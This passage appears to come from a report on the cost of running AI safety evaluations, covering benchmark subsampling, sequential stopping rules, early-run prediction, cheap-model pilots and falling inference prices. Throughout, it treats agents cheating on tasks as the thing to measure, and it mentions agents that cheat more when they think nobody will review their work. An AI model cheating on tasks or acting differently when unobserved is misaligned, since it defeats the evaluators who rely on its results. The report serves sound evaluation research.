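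The delay can also make an agent lose its prompt caching discount, which is larger than the batch discount. Rereading the history in the earlier 200-step example costs $101 with Claude Opus 4.8 at full price, $50 at the batch price and $11 with ordinary caching. The software developer Willison (2024) reported that the two discounts can be combined, but this works only if each batch finishes before the stored text expires. Grading is a much better use of batches, even in agent studies, because the judge reads a finished transcript and replies once.

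### Running fewer tasks

Researchers have long known that they can shrink a benchmark of single questions. Hugging Face recounts that Perlitz and colleagues cut the computing HELM needs by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. tinyBenchmarks replaced the 14,000 questions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 100 selected ones and estimated scores to within about 2%. This works because a small share of the questions often accounts for most of the difference between models.

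Very small subsets of a benchmark can only separate models whose scores are far apart. Some earlier work had suggested using as few as ten questions. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, found that with so few questions, no selection method could consistently rank two models whose MMLU-Pro scores differed by 3.5 points. Ranking similar models often took as many as 250 questions, and at that size a random sample did about as well as a carefully chosen one.

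Agent benchmarks shrink much less. They have dozens or hundreds of tasks to begin with, and results depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. If a fraction p of agents pass a task, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to

p × (1 − p)

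This is 0.25 for a task that half of agents pass and 0.05 for one that 95% pass. A task that all agents pass or all fail can't help rank them.

On seven agent benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which cut costs by a factor of roughly 2 to 3.5. The median cost of testing an agent on GAIA would fall from $140 to about $70. Rankings based on the remaining tasks had an average correlation of about 0.95 with rankings based on the full benchmarks. The rule didn't work on an eighth benchmark, SciCode, because it had only four tasks of medium difficulty.

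Someone also has to run five to ten agents on the full benchmark before the rule is usable, and about 15 before it is stable. This costs nothing if the results are already public, but a group that has just written its own 50 tasks would have to pay for the runs.

### How many tasks until the verdict is clear?

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, approached the problem through pairs of agents. The study took complete public results, revealed the tasks in random order, and checked how soon the partial results supported the same verdict as the full benchmark. At each point, the method could name a verdict or leave the pair undecided. A share of the tasks counted as enough if it met three conditions:

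- the partial verdict was wrong at most 5% of the time in either direction;
- the tasks covered every group in the benchmark, such as each software project, roughly in proportion;
- at most 25% of comparisons remained undecided.

The table gives the smallest share that met all three. The columns differ in how large a lead the group needs before it prefers one agent.

| Benchmark | Agents compared | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
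|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps) | 18 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 4 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 24 | Not enough at 95% | 55% | 35% |

So running only part of the benchmark would save more than 80% of the runs on AppWorld but at most 10% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Verified and Lite, the obstacle was that too many comparisons stayed undecided. With a quarter of the Verified tasks, wrong verdicts were already rare, but 94% of the comparisons were undecided. On Lite, 27% were still undecided with 95% of the tasks.

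Some of those undecided cases don't matter much. In the "any lead" column, an agent wins by solving one more of Lite's 300 tasks, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified moves by several points from one run to the next. Rerunning the whole benchmark could easily reverse a verdict that depends on one task.

Huang also tested running the cheapest tasks first. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but it never covered all the types of customer service in the right proportions. It also missed four of the five cases where one agent led another by more than five points. The test involved only four agents, but there is good reason to expect the same elsewhere because cheap tasks tend to be short and easy.

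The results describe past agents on fixed sets of tasks, so a group can't tell from them whether a new benchmark will behave like AppWorld or like SWE-bench Verified. A group that plans to stop early should therefore keep enough money to finish the benchmark.

### Rankings and rates of misbehaviour

Most safety studies report a rate, and a method that preserves rankings may not preserve rates. Ndzomga found this even for ordinary task success. When the agents came from an unfamiliar scaffold, the best task subsets still ranked about 90% of agent pairs correctly, but they explained only 65% of the variation in full scores. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute ability.

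The distortion could be much worse for misbehaviour. Imagine a benchmark of 100 tasks on which earlier agents cheated at these rates:

- 2% of runs on 80 of the tasks;
- 50% on 15 tasks;
- 90% on the other five.

The overall cheating rate is 13.6%. A filter that keeps tasks with rates between 30% and 70% would keep the 15 in the middle and give a rate of 50%. If the cheating rate were below 30% on every task, the filter would keep nothing. It would also miss the effect of an instruction that made agents start cheating on tasks where they had always been honest, which may be the effect the study is meant to detect.

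The choice of test questions can reverse a result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-8B, a small open-weight model, on school mathematics. The fine-tuned model gave harmful replies much less often than the original on one set of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench, but more often on another, BeaverTails-Intent.

A random subset doesn't have this problem. Its expected rate equals the rate on the full set, and the loss of precision is easy to calculate. For example, halving the number of tasks widens the interval by about 40%. I therefore expect little benefit from clever selection in a safety study unless the group reweights the results to match the original mix of tasks.

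### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a group keeps every task but can afford only a few more runs than there are tasks. Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of repeats assumes that the group can buy more tasks. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, start instead from a fixed list of tasks and a fixed number of runs:

1. Plan several runs of every task, say five runs of each of 880 programming problems. The target is the average result of all 4,400.
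2. Carry out one randomly chosen run of each problem.
3. Spend what is left on a second run of some randomly chosen problems. A budget of 1,100 runs leaves 220 for this.
4. Count the problems on which the two runs disagree, and use the count to calculate the confidence interval.

Two runs of a task with success rate p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the rate of disagreement estimates μ_w, the average variance within a task. If 22 of the 220 pairs disagree, μ_w is about 0.05, and the standard error due to random output is roughly 0.75 points. Treating the 1,100 runs as independent would give a standard error of 1.5 points at a success rate of 50%. Without second runs, the group could not know that the smaller figure was justified.

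Cheng and colleagues use a more cautious calculation, which guarantees that a 95% interval contains the target at least 95% of the time. They tested it on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, for 16 model configurations. With 1,100 runs, their interval was narrower in 15 of the 16 cases than the one from choosing runs completely at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Random choice typically needed 1,760 runs to match that precision.

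The method mostly failed for agents, giving a narrower interval in only 6 of 144 conditions. One likely reason is that its guarantee requires a safety margin that is large when there are few tasks. In an artificial test where repeated runs always gave the same result, the interval was 31% wider than the random design's with 128 tasks and 34% narrower with 512. Most agent benchmarks have closer to 128 tasks than 512.

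The guarantee also covers only the listed tasks, so a claim about programming tasks in general needs a wider interval.

### Checking results as they arrive

A group can also save by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. It might plan 1,360 runs to tell a 10% cheating rate from a 15% one, but if the true rates are 10% and 30%, about 120 runs would be enough.

Stopping early with ordinary statistics is unsafe. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If a group checks its results at ten evenly spaced points and stops the first time the interval excludes zero, it will find a difference that doesn't exist about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

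Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every check. One way to build it is to bet against each possible value. To test whether an agent's cheating rate could be m, start with an imaginary dollar and multiply it after each run by

1 + λ × (Z − m)

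where Z is 1 if the agent cheated and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the run. If m is the true rate, the bet is fair, and a fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. When the stake reaches $20, the group can rule out m with 95% confidence, however often it has looked.

With m = 10% and λ = −1, for example, the group bets that the agent cheats in fewer than 10% of runs. Each clean run multiplies the stake by 1.1, so the stake passes $20 after 32 clean runs, compared with the 29 required by the exact calculation behind the rule of three. If one run shows cheating, the stake falls to a tenth of its value, and the group needs 57 runs in all, compared with 46 in a study whose size was fixed in advance. The extra runs are needed because the group can stop or continue at any point. *CELEUS* (2026) offers a related method and adds cheap approximate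 scores, so that fewer answers need proper grading.

Hsu and Shekhar tried to save more by using earlier models' results to choose the most informative question each time. Sometimes picking questions at random worked better. Their analysis suggests this was because the method predicted the new model's results wrongly and concentrated too much on a few questions.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes AISI software that stops a test once a Bayesian model's range of plausible scores is narrow enough. In nine tests with about 2,000 planned trials each, it stopped after 3% to 43% of the trials, and the score differed from the full result by an average of 0.6 points. When a behaviour's estimated rate is below 1%, the software treats the range as five times wider than it is, so it runs more trials before stopping.

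These savings are relative to a generous plan of ten runs on each of 200 questions. A group that could afford only 500 runs would save much less, as Pilditch acknowledges. The ranges can also be too narrow. In a simulation of pass-or-fail results, ranges meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. That error rate is acceptable for deciding where to spend the next $100, but a confidence sequence is better when a safety claim depends on the upper limit.

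All these methods can mislead if the early tasks differ from the later ones. Many benchmarks order their tasks by source or difficulty, so the group has to shuffle them first. AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, can shuffle them, but doesn't by default.

### Predicting how a run will end

The methods described so far reduce the number of runs, but some recent projects try to shorten each run by predicting its result. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) points out that an agent that misunderstands a bug early on tends to open the wrong files and then make edits that fit its mistake. A failure may therefore be visible long before the run ends. Success can also be visible early. In one recorded run of 45 steps, the agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23 and spent the remaining steps testing it.

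*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained two small classifiers on more than 21,000 recorded runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure. The classifiers use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and the time since the last edit. When either prediction reaches a high enough confidence, the software stops the run and records the predicted result rather than automatically counting the run as a failure.

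On SWE-bench Verified, the software stopped 35% of runs and correctly predicted the outcomes of 95% of those. It saved 33% of input tokens and 29% of output tokens, and changed an agent's score by 1.1 points on average. One pass of GPT-5.5 through that benchmark costs $760, so the software would save about $230. The results quickly become less reliable as the savings grow. A looser setting removed 63% of the steps but changed scores by 4.1 points. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested a similar method and found that when the savings doubled, about a quarter of the predictions for stopped runs were wrong.

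Even when the average error is only one or two points, the error in a comparison can be larger. On Terminal-Bench, the predictions lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.6 points in one scaffold and by 1.2 in another. A study comparing those two scaffolds would have gotten the difference wrong by 3.4 points, about as much as many of the effects researchers look for. The classifiers also worked less well on scaffolds that weren't in their training data.

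I think this saving is unsafe for a study of misbehaviour. The classifiers predict whether the agent will pass, not whether it will cheat on the way. An agent has the most to gain from cheating when it is about to fail, which is when the software stops it. A group could train a classifier to predict cheating, but it would need many recorded examples, which are hard to collect for rare behaviour. If it used such a classifier, it should let a random tenth of the stopped runs finish, to measure how often the predictions are wrong.

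### Graded scores

Pass-or-fail scoring discards information, because an agent that nearly finished a task can get the same result as one that did nothing. METR says that comparing an agent's exact score with what people achieve in different amounts of time is "much more statistically efficient" than checking only whether it beat a single human result.

Using ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed to study misbehaviour. Suppose a judge rates how seriously each run breaks the rules, the ratings follow a bell curve, and the worst 10% count as cheating. If an instruction shifts the whole curve so that 15% of runs count as cheating, the average rating rises by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Detecting that shift takes about 260 runs per condition with the ratings, compared with 680 with the yes-or-no verdict. At $10 a run, the total cost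 for two conditions falls from $13,600 to $5,200.

But that calculation assumes the instruction affects every run a little. If it leaves most runs unchanged and makes a few much worse, the average barely moves, and counting the serious cases may work better. Trivial violations can also raise the average. The safest approach is to decide in advance which measure matters, use the ratings for the main comparison, and report the number of serious cases beside it.

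In Pilditch's tests, the software skipped an average of 95% of trials with scores on a continuous scale, 75% with scores in 11 categories, and 73% with pass-or-fail results. The gap between continuous and pass-or-fail scores may overstate the benefit of grading, because the pass-or-fail tests used different models and questions. Scores that all lie close together also narrow the estimated range quickly, even if they are no better at telling two models apart.

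METR notes that some tasks have no meaningful partial score, so they give only a yes-or-no result, and that measuring human performance at one point is easier than measuring the whole curve.

### Piloting on a cheaper model

A group can also develop its study on a cheap model and use a frontier model only for the final version. Suppose it wants to test ten instructions and needs 1,360 runs for each. At 18 cents a run, GPT-5.6 Luna's average cost on the Intelligence Index, testing all ten would cost about $2,450. Confirming the most interesting one on a frontier model at $10 a run would add $13,600. Testing all ten on the frontier model would cost $136,000.

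Testing on a cheap model first works well for finding faults, because a broken scaffold or an ambiguous task will usually cause trouble with any model. The cheap model is much less certain to show the same behaviour as the expensive one.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded against open-weight models and found no general relationship between a model's size and its safety. Larger models were safer in the Gemma family but less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families. *aiXamine* (2026) attributes most of the variation in safety to post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Models with the same base but different post-training often differed more than models from different companies. *aiXamine* also found that very small models may be unable to learn complex safety behaviour.

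Results from frontier models support the same caution. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra had almost equal cheating rates, so a pilot on the cheaper model would have been a good guide to the other. The same approach would have badly misled researchers studying Google's models, because Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. In Vaid's study, seeing a cheat accepted led most agents to cheat, but not Claude Opus 5.5.

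Testing several model sizes and extrapolating the trend to larger models is not always reliable. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that some trends reverse as models grow, and that most comparable studies cover only two to five sizes or mix model families.

There is better evidence that a technique developed on small models can transfer to large ones. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) cites work on steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that change its behaviour. Vectors learned on models of about a billion parameters, and translated to fit much larger ones, suppressed harmful behaviour nearly as well as vectors learned on the large models themselves. Small models can therefore be useful for developing a method, but this result doesn't show that they misbehave at the same rate as large ones or for the same reasons.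 Applying the method also requires access to the large model's internals.

A group therefore has reason to test a frontier model after a positive result on a cheap one, and shouldn't skip the test just because the result was negative. It should also use a few runs of the frontier model to re-estimate its costs and sample size, because both depend on how that model behaves.

### Reusing other groups' runs

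Researchers can avoid paying for a new run by reusing somebody else's results. Hugging Face complains that a lab, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, and that almost none of them publish the individual outputs in a usable form. It argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. It gives no calculation for this, and for agents, using a result twice saves only about as much as Ndzomga's filter alone.

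The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, has built a shared format and repository called Every Eval Ever. According to *Every Eval Ever* (2026), each record states who ran the test, on which model, with which settings and how they calculated the score, and can include the individual outputs. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a tool that converts results from three widely used evaluation programs, including Inspect. Contributors may leave fields blank, which makes old results easier to add, but many records may therefore lack the detail needed for reanalysis. *Evaluation Cards*, a related reporting tool, covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and shows systematic gaps in what people report.

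Ndzomga reused records of 242 agent runs through whole benchmarks, which had cost others about $46,000. Huang, Cheng and Shi and their colleagues also worked mainly from recorded results. Ndzomga asks for every benchmark to come with a simple file that has one row for each agent and task. This file costs almost nothing to produce, and it is enough to estimate how much tasks differ and to plan a sample.

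Safety research usually needs the full transcripts too. A group can search them for kinds of misbehaviour that the original researchers never considered. Having GPT-6.2 Sol read 2,000 agent transcripts of 200,000 tokens each would cost about $800, or $400 with a half-price batch discount. Producing those transcripts at $10 a run would cost $20,000. The group can also test a new judge on old transcripts, or show a guard model recorded actions, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger did for less than $9.

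Old runs can't show how an agent would have behaved under different conditions. Researchers can't learn from an archive whether a model cheats more when it believes that nobody will review its work, unless someone told the model this in some of the archived runs. They also need new runs to test a new model, a new tool or a larger token budget.

Using old runs as one half of a comparison saves money but can bias the result. If a group already knew the ordinary cheating rate exactly, it could tell 10% from 15% with about 400 new runs instead of 1,360, at a cost of $4,000 instead of $13,600. But the old runs may have used another version of the scaffold, or even a different model behind the same name. If that difference alone moved the cheating rate by three points, the group would mistake the shift for more than half of the five-point effect it was looking for. Repeating 100 of the old runs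 wouldn't reliably reveal the problem, because the 95% interval for a 10% rate would extend about six points either side.

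## Will falling prices solve the problem?

A group that can't afford a study today may be able to afford it later if AI gets cheaper, depending on what it wants to test. The price of reaching a fixed level of performance, such as a given score on a science test, has fallen very quickly. The cost of testing the newest model on tasks hard enough to challenge it has not fallen with it, and by some measures has risen.

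### The price of a fixed level of performance

In 2025, Epoch AI made one of the best-known estimates of how fast prices are falling. Its researchers chose a benchmark and a target score, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. They went through models in order of release and kept each one that set a new lowest price for reaching the target. In March 2023 the only such model was GPT-4, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 scored higher for 12 cents. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the kept models' prices gave a decline of 40-fold a year.

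Across six benchmarks and a range of target scores, the price of reaching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. These numbers are a poor basis for planning a study because they mostly track prices per token, and Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they write so many more tokens. The fastest falls also date from after January 2024, when developers seem to have begun tailoring their training to benchmarks more often.

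Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the whole bill instead, and included reasoning models. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025, then fitted the equation

log(cost of the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

where logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c shows how the cost changes over time for models with the same score. With time in years and natural logarithms, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year.

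The main analysis excluded any model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The last column shows the result with every model included.

| Benchmark | Data points | Annual fall, good-value models | 90% interval | Annual fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
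| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified is wide enough to include cost increases of almost 50% a year. It is the only one of the three benchmarks that tests the model as an agent, so the evidence is weakest for agent studies, which outside groups find hardest to afford.

How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. The cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models and 1.7-fold a year among the lowest-scoring ones. A group that already uses a small, cheap model has less to gain from waiting for lower prices.

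Estimates of this kind can change greatly with the weighting and data used. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had fallen by a median of 73-fold a year across score levels. Giving more weight to the more precise estimates raised the figure to 32,000-fold. Most of that came from one score level, where the series included the unusually expensive o1. Without that level, the weighted figure was 27-fold.

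In February 2026, Epoch AI's own *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* put the fall at a much more modest "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year and acknowledged that the earlier estimate isn't ideal evidence for reasoning models. On FrontierMath, for example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the fall in the price of AI at 13-fold over a year. Five- to tenfold a year therefore looks like a sensible planning figure for single questions, but it is closer to a guess for agents.

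### Can the fall continue?

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of falling prices by looking first at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of computing. Among those that offered good value, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of about 1.4, and better models and software for the remaining factor of roughly three. Closed models' prices fell faster, which suggests that their developers were also accepting smaller margins.

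Hardware improvements alone would lower costs slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the same computation would take almost six years to become ten times cheaper. Groups that rent their chips may save less. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rental prices rose during 2026 while token prices fell sharply.

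Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The cuts could be sudden. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna on 26 June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut those prices to $0.20 and $1.20 on 30 July (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). A group that waited from mid-July to August could have run five times as many tests on the same model for the same money. But no group could have planned on that, and a price war can end. Google's promotional rate for Gemini 4 Carbon, for instance, doubled at the start of December.

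Epoch AI gives some technical reasons why the fall in prices might slow. Much of the fall comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Models below a certain size probably can't be capable agents, however well they are trained. Distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do particularly well on benchmarks, so the benchmarks may exaggerate how much cheaper real ability has become. This is a serious problem for safety research, which often studies how models behave in unusual situations.

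### The bill for the newest model

None of this has made evaluation cheaper overall. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year, in the same data that showed 5- to 10-fold falls at a fixed score. For example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement in the score takes 100 times as much inference, the bill for the best model rises tenfold.

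The 3- to 18-fold range is uncertain, because only a handful of models held the record on each benchmark. Across all the models in the data, including those that set no records, the typical cost of running GPQA Diamond rose, while that of SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant, though a few models cost thousands of dollars. Newer models cost less for a given level of performance, but they were also larger and reasoned for longer. The analysis leaves out newer agent benchmarks, which Gundlach and colleagues describe as "becoming prohibitively expensive". It also ends in November 2025, before the price war, so the rise may have slowed since.

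A group could test only models that fit a fixed budget. On GPQA Diamond, this would have left it well behind, because Gundlach and colleagues found that scores improved only about half as fast when they held cost constant. The group would have lost much less on SWE-bench Verified and the mathematics test, where the best models improved only 12% to 14% faster than good-value models did at constant cost.

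In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025), who also worked on Epoch AI's first price estimate, points out that a reasoning model can do more if someone spends more on running it. A safety evaluator can therefore spend heavily today to see what ordinary users will be able to do cheaply later. Cottier thinks that doing this thoroughly might cost millions of dollars a year. This spending gives evaluators advance warning, while a group that waits for the price to fall will be testing an ability that many other people can already afford.

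Suppose a new model can find and exploit a kind of software flaw, but only in runs that cost $1,000. Few criminals would pay that much. If the price falls tenfold a year, the same attack costs $100 after one year and $10 after two. An evaluator who pays for the $1,000 runs at the start gives defenders most of those two years to prepare.

### The dispute over agents

For agents, researchers disagree about whether costs at the frontier are rising at all, once they allow for the fact that agents now do longer tasks. The philosopher Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), asked what an agent costs per hour of human work:

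hourly cost = cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon ÷ length of that horizon

If an agent has a time horizon of two hours and such a task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10.

Ord took the data from a METR chart that shows how an agent's time horizon grows as METR raises the spending limit for each task. The curves rise steeply and then flatten. Ord marked a "sweet spot" on each curve, where the hourly cost is lowest, and a "saturation point", where the curve has nearly flattened and spending 10% more lengthens the time horizon by only 1%.

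At the sweet spot, hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs were far higher near the top of each curve, at $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 for o3 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. At both points, agents with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that some progress in time horizons comes from spending that can't keep growing.

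Ord acknowledges that the chart covers few models and that METR estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from the price of the older and very expensive o1. These models have the highest hourly costs, so correcting their prices could remove much of the trend.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, replied in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that a run might cost more for two reasons. The agent may be doing a bigger job, which would also cost more if a person did it, or it may be using more computing for a job of the same size. Only the second brings agents closer to costing as much as people. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from agents doing bigger jobs, but the post's charts use invented data, so it is an argument about how to read the evidence.

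A later analysis that Redwood Research published tested the idea on METR's records of individual runs. It used a different measure:

cost ratio = cost of a successful run ÷ cost of paying a person to do the same task

The analysis covered tasks that each model had solved and that were close in length to that model's time horizon. Recent frontier models typically solved these tasks for about 3% of the human cost, and the ratio showed no upward trend from one model to the next. Limiting agents' spending made little difference to the pace of progress. The length of task that agents could complete within the limit doubled about every three months, whether the limit was a quarter of the human cost or a thirty-second.

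The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as the cost of a task. Ord uses the spending limit an agent needs to reach a given time horizon, whereas the later analysis uses what the agent actually spent. For GPT-5, successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, but on METR's chart, GPT-5 needs a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. The limit is higher because METR estimates the horizon from tasks of all lengths, so success on a four-hour task raises the horizon. Ord's method therefore takes a limit high enough to pay for four-hour tasks and divides it by a horizon of about an hour and a half. Compared with the median cost of successful runs, this method overstated hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

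The later analysis is more convincing on the trend because it covers more models and uses their actual token counts. Its 3% figure is less reliable. METR's records give only the total number of tokens in a run, so the analysis had to assume that about half were input and half output. The figure also counts only successful runs, which favours tasks that happened to be cheap. Including failures raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but changed it little for most other models. An outside group should budget from the figures that include failures.

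Epoch AI's objection to Ord is that all the models on the chart were among the best available when they came out, so the chart shows what a new ability costs at first but can't show how quickly that cost falls. Ord doesn't deny that it falls, but he writes that people would have to wait for the price of new abilities to come down before using them widely. That delay is an inconvenience for most businesses, but a group that wants to test a model at release has to pay the initial cost.

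### A constant share of a growing cost

Even if Redwood Research is right, runs become more expensive for anyone testing agents at the limit of their ability. An agent that costs 3% as much as a $120-an-hour engineer costs $3.60 for a task that takes the engineer an hour. The table applies this rate to the earlier comparison of 10% and 15% cheating rates, which takes 1,360 independent runs.

| Length of task for a person | Cost of one run | Cost of 1,360 runs |
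|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $7 | $9,800 |
| 16 hours | $58 | $78,000 |
| 40 hours | $144 | $196,000 |

Claude Opus 4.7's $251 MirrorCode run suggests that these figures are the right order of magnitude, or somewhat high. If an engineer paid $120 an hour would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same task, the run cost between 0.3% and 2.6% of the engineer's pay.

If time horizons double every three months and the ratio stays at 3%, the cost of a run on a task at the horizon rises 16-fold in a year. A company may not mind, since it also gets 16 times as much work from the run, but a research group still gets only one observation per run, however long the task is.

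The group could keep using two-hour tasks, which would become cheaper every year and would be fine for some research questions. But the newest models would soon solve nearly all of those tasks without cheating, and an agent has little reason to cheat on a task it can easily do.

### Waiting a year with a $50,000 study

Suppose a study would cost $50,000 in inference today. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold, a model with the same ability could do the same runs for $5,000 to $10,000 a year from now. More generally, if prices fall by a factor of f each year, the number of years until a study that costs C fits a budget of B is

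ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(f)

The results in the table depend heavily on f. The slowest rate is the one Gundlach and colleagues found for the weakest models, and the fastest is the median of Epoch AI's first estimate.

| Annual fall | Cost after one year | Wait until it costs $10,000 | Wait until it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | $29,400 | 3 years | 7.4 years |
| 5-fold | $10,000 | 1 year | 2.4 years |
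| 10-fold | $5,000 | 8 months | 1.7 years |
| 50-fold | $1,000 | 5 months | 1 year |

A group that already has the $50,000 could instead use the lower prices to buy a larger sample. At $10 a run, it can afford 5,000 runs now, enough to detect a rise of about 2.4 percentage points from a 10% cheating rate. After a 5- to 10-fold fall in price, it could afford 25,000 to 50,000 runs and detect a rise of about one point or slightly less, but it would need far more tasks to make use of the extra runs. Staff costs also wouldn't fall with the price of inference. If $20,000 of a $50,000 budget goes on staff, the same study would cost $23,000 to $26,000 a year later.

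These savings also require the group to switch models. Until the recent cuts, closed models rarely became cheaper after release, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one that had. Some older open-weight models became more expensive because the cheapest hosts stopped offering them. Prices fall mostly because new, cheaper models match an old model's score, but two models with the same score can cheat at very different rates. A group that waits a year and switches to a cheaper model may therefore get a precise result that doesn't apply to the model it meant to study.

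However, a group that tests the best model each year might see its costs rise. If the 3- to 18-fold annual rise reported by Gundlach and colleagues continued, the $50,000 study would cost $150,000 to $900,000 a year later. The 2026 price cuts make the upper end of that range unlikely, but the group still has no good reason to expect a 5- to 10-fold saving.

### What can wait

Waiting makes most sense when the question isn't about one particular model. This is often true of research into mechanisms, such as which steps in a reasoning trace lead to deception. Resampling the 20 traces in *Thought Anchors* would cost about $24,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's price. A year later, the same work on an equally capable model might cost $2,400 to $4,800. By then, an open-weight model might also be as capable, which would let researchers see the raw trace. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* most recently estimated,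 in October 2026, that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities.

Much work on methods can wait too. A team can use last year's models or recorded runs to test whether a new statistical design gives accurate intervals. Replications can also wait if the original model stays available, though other researchers may meanwhile build on a result that a replication would have overturned.

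Research on the risks of a newly released model can't wait for prices to fall. GPT-6 Astra set records in September 2026, and OpenAI had replaced it by late November. A group that waited three months to study it would have missed nearly the whole period in which it was OpenAI's leading model. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a three-month wait saves only 33% to 44%, and even that saving applies to other models of similar ability rather than to GPT-6 Astra itself.

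A group in that position can do the most urgent work first. At $10 a run, $3,000 pays for 300 runs on varied scenarios in the first weeks after release. If the agent misbehaves in none of them, the group can rule out a misbehavior rate above about 1%. If it misbehaves in 30, users and the developer need to know immediately, but the group can wait until runs are cheaper to find out whether the true rate is 8% or 12%, provided that the company still sells the model then.
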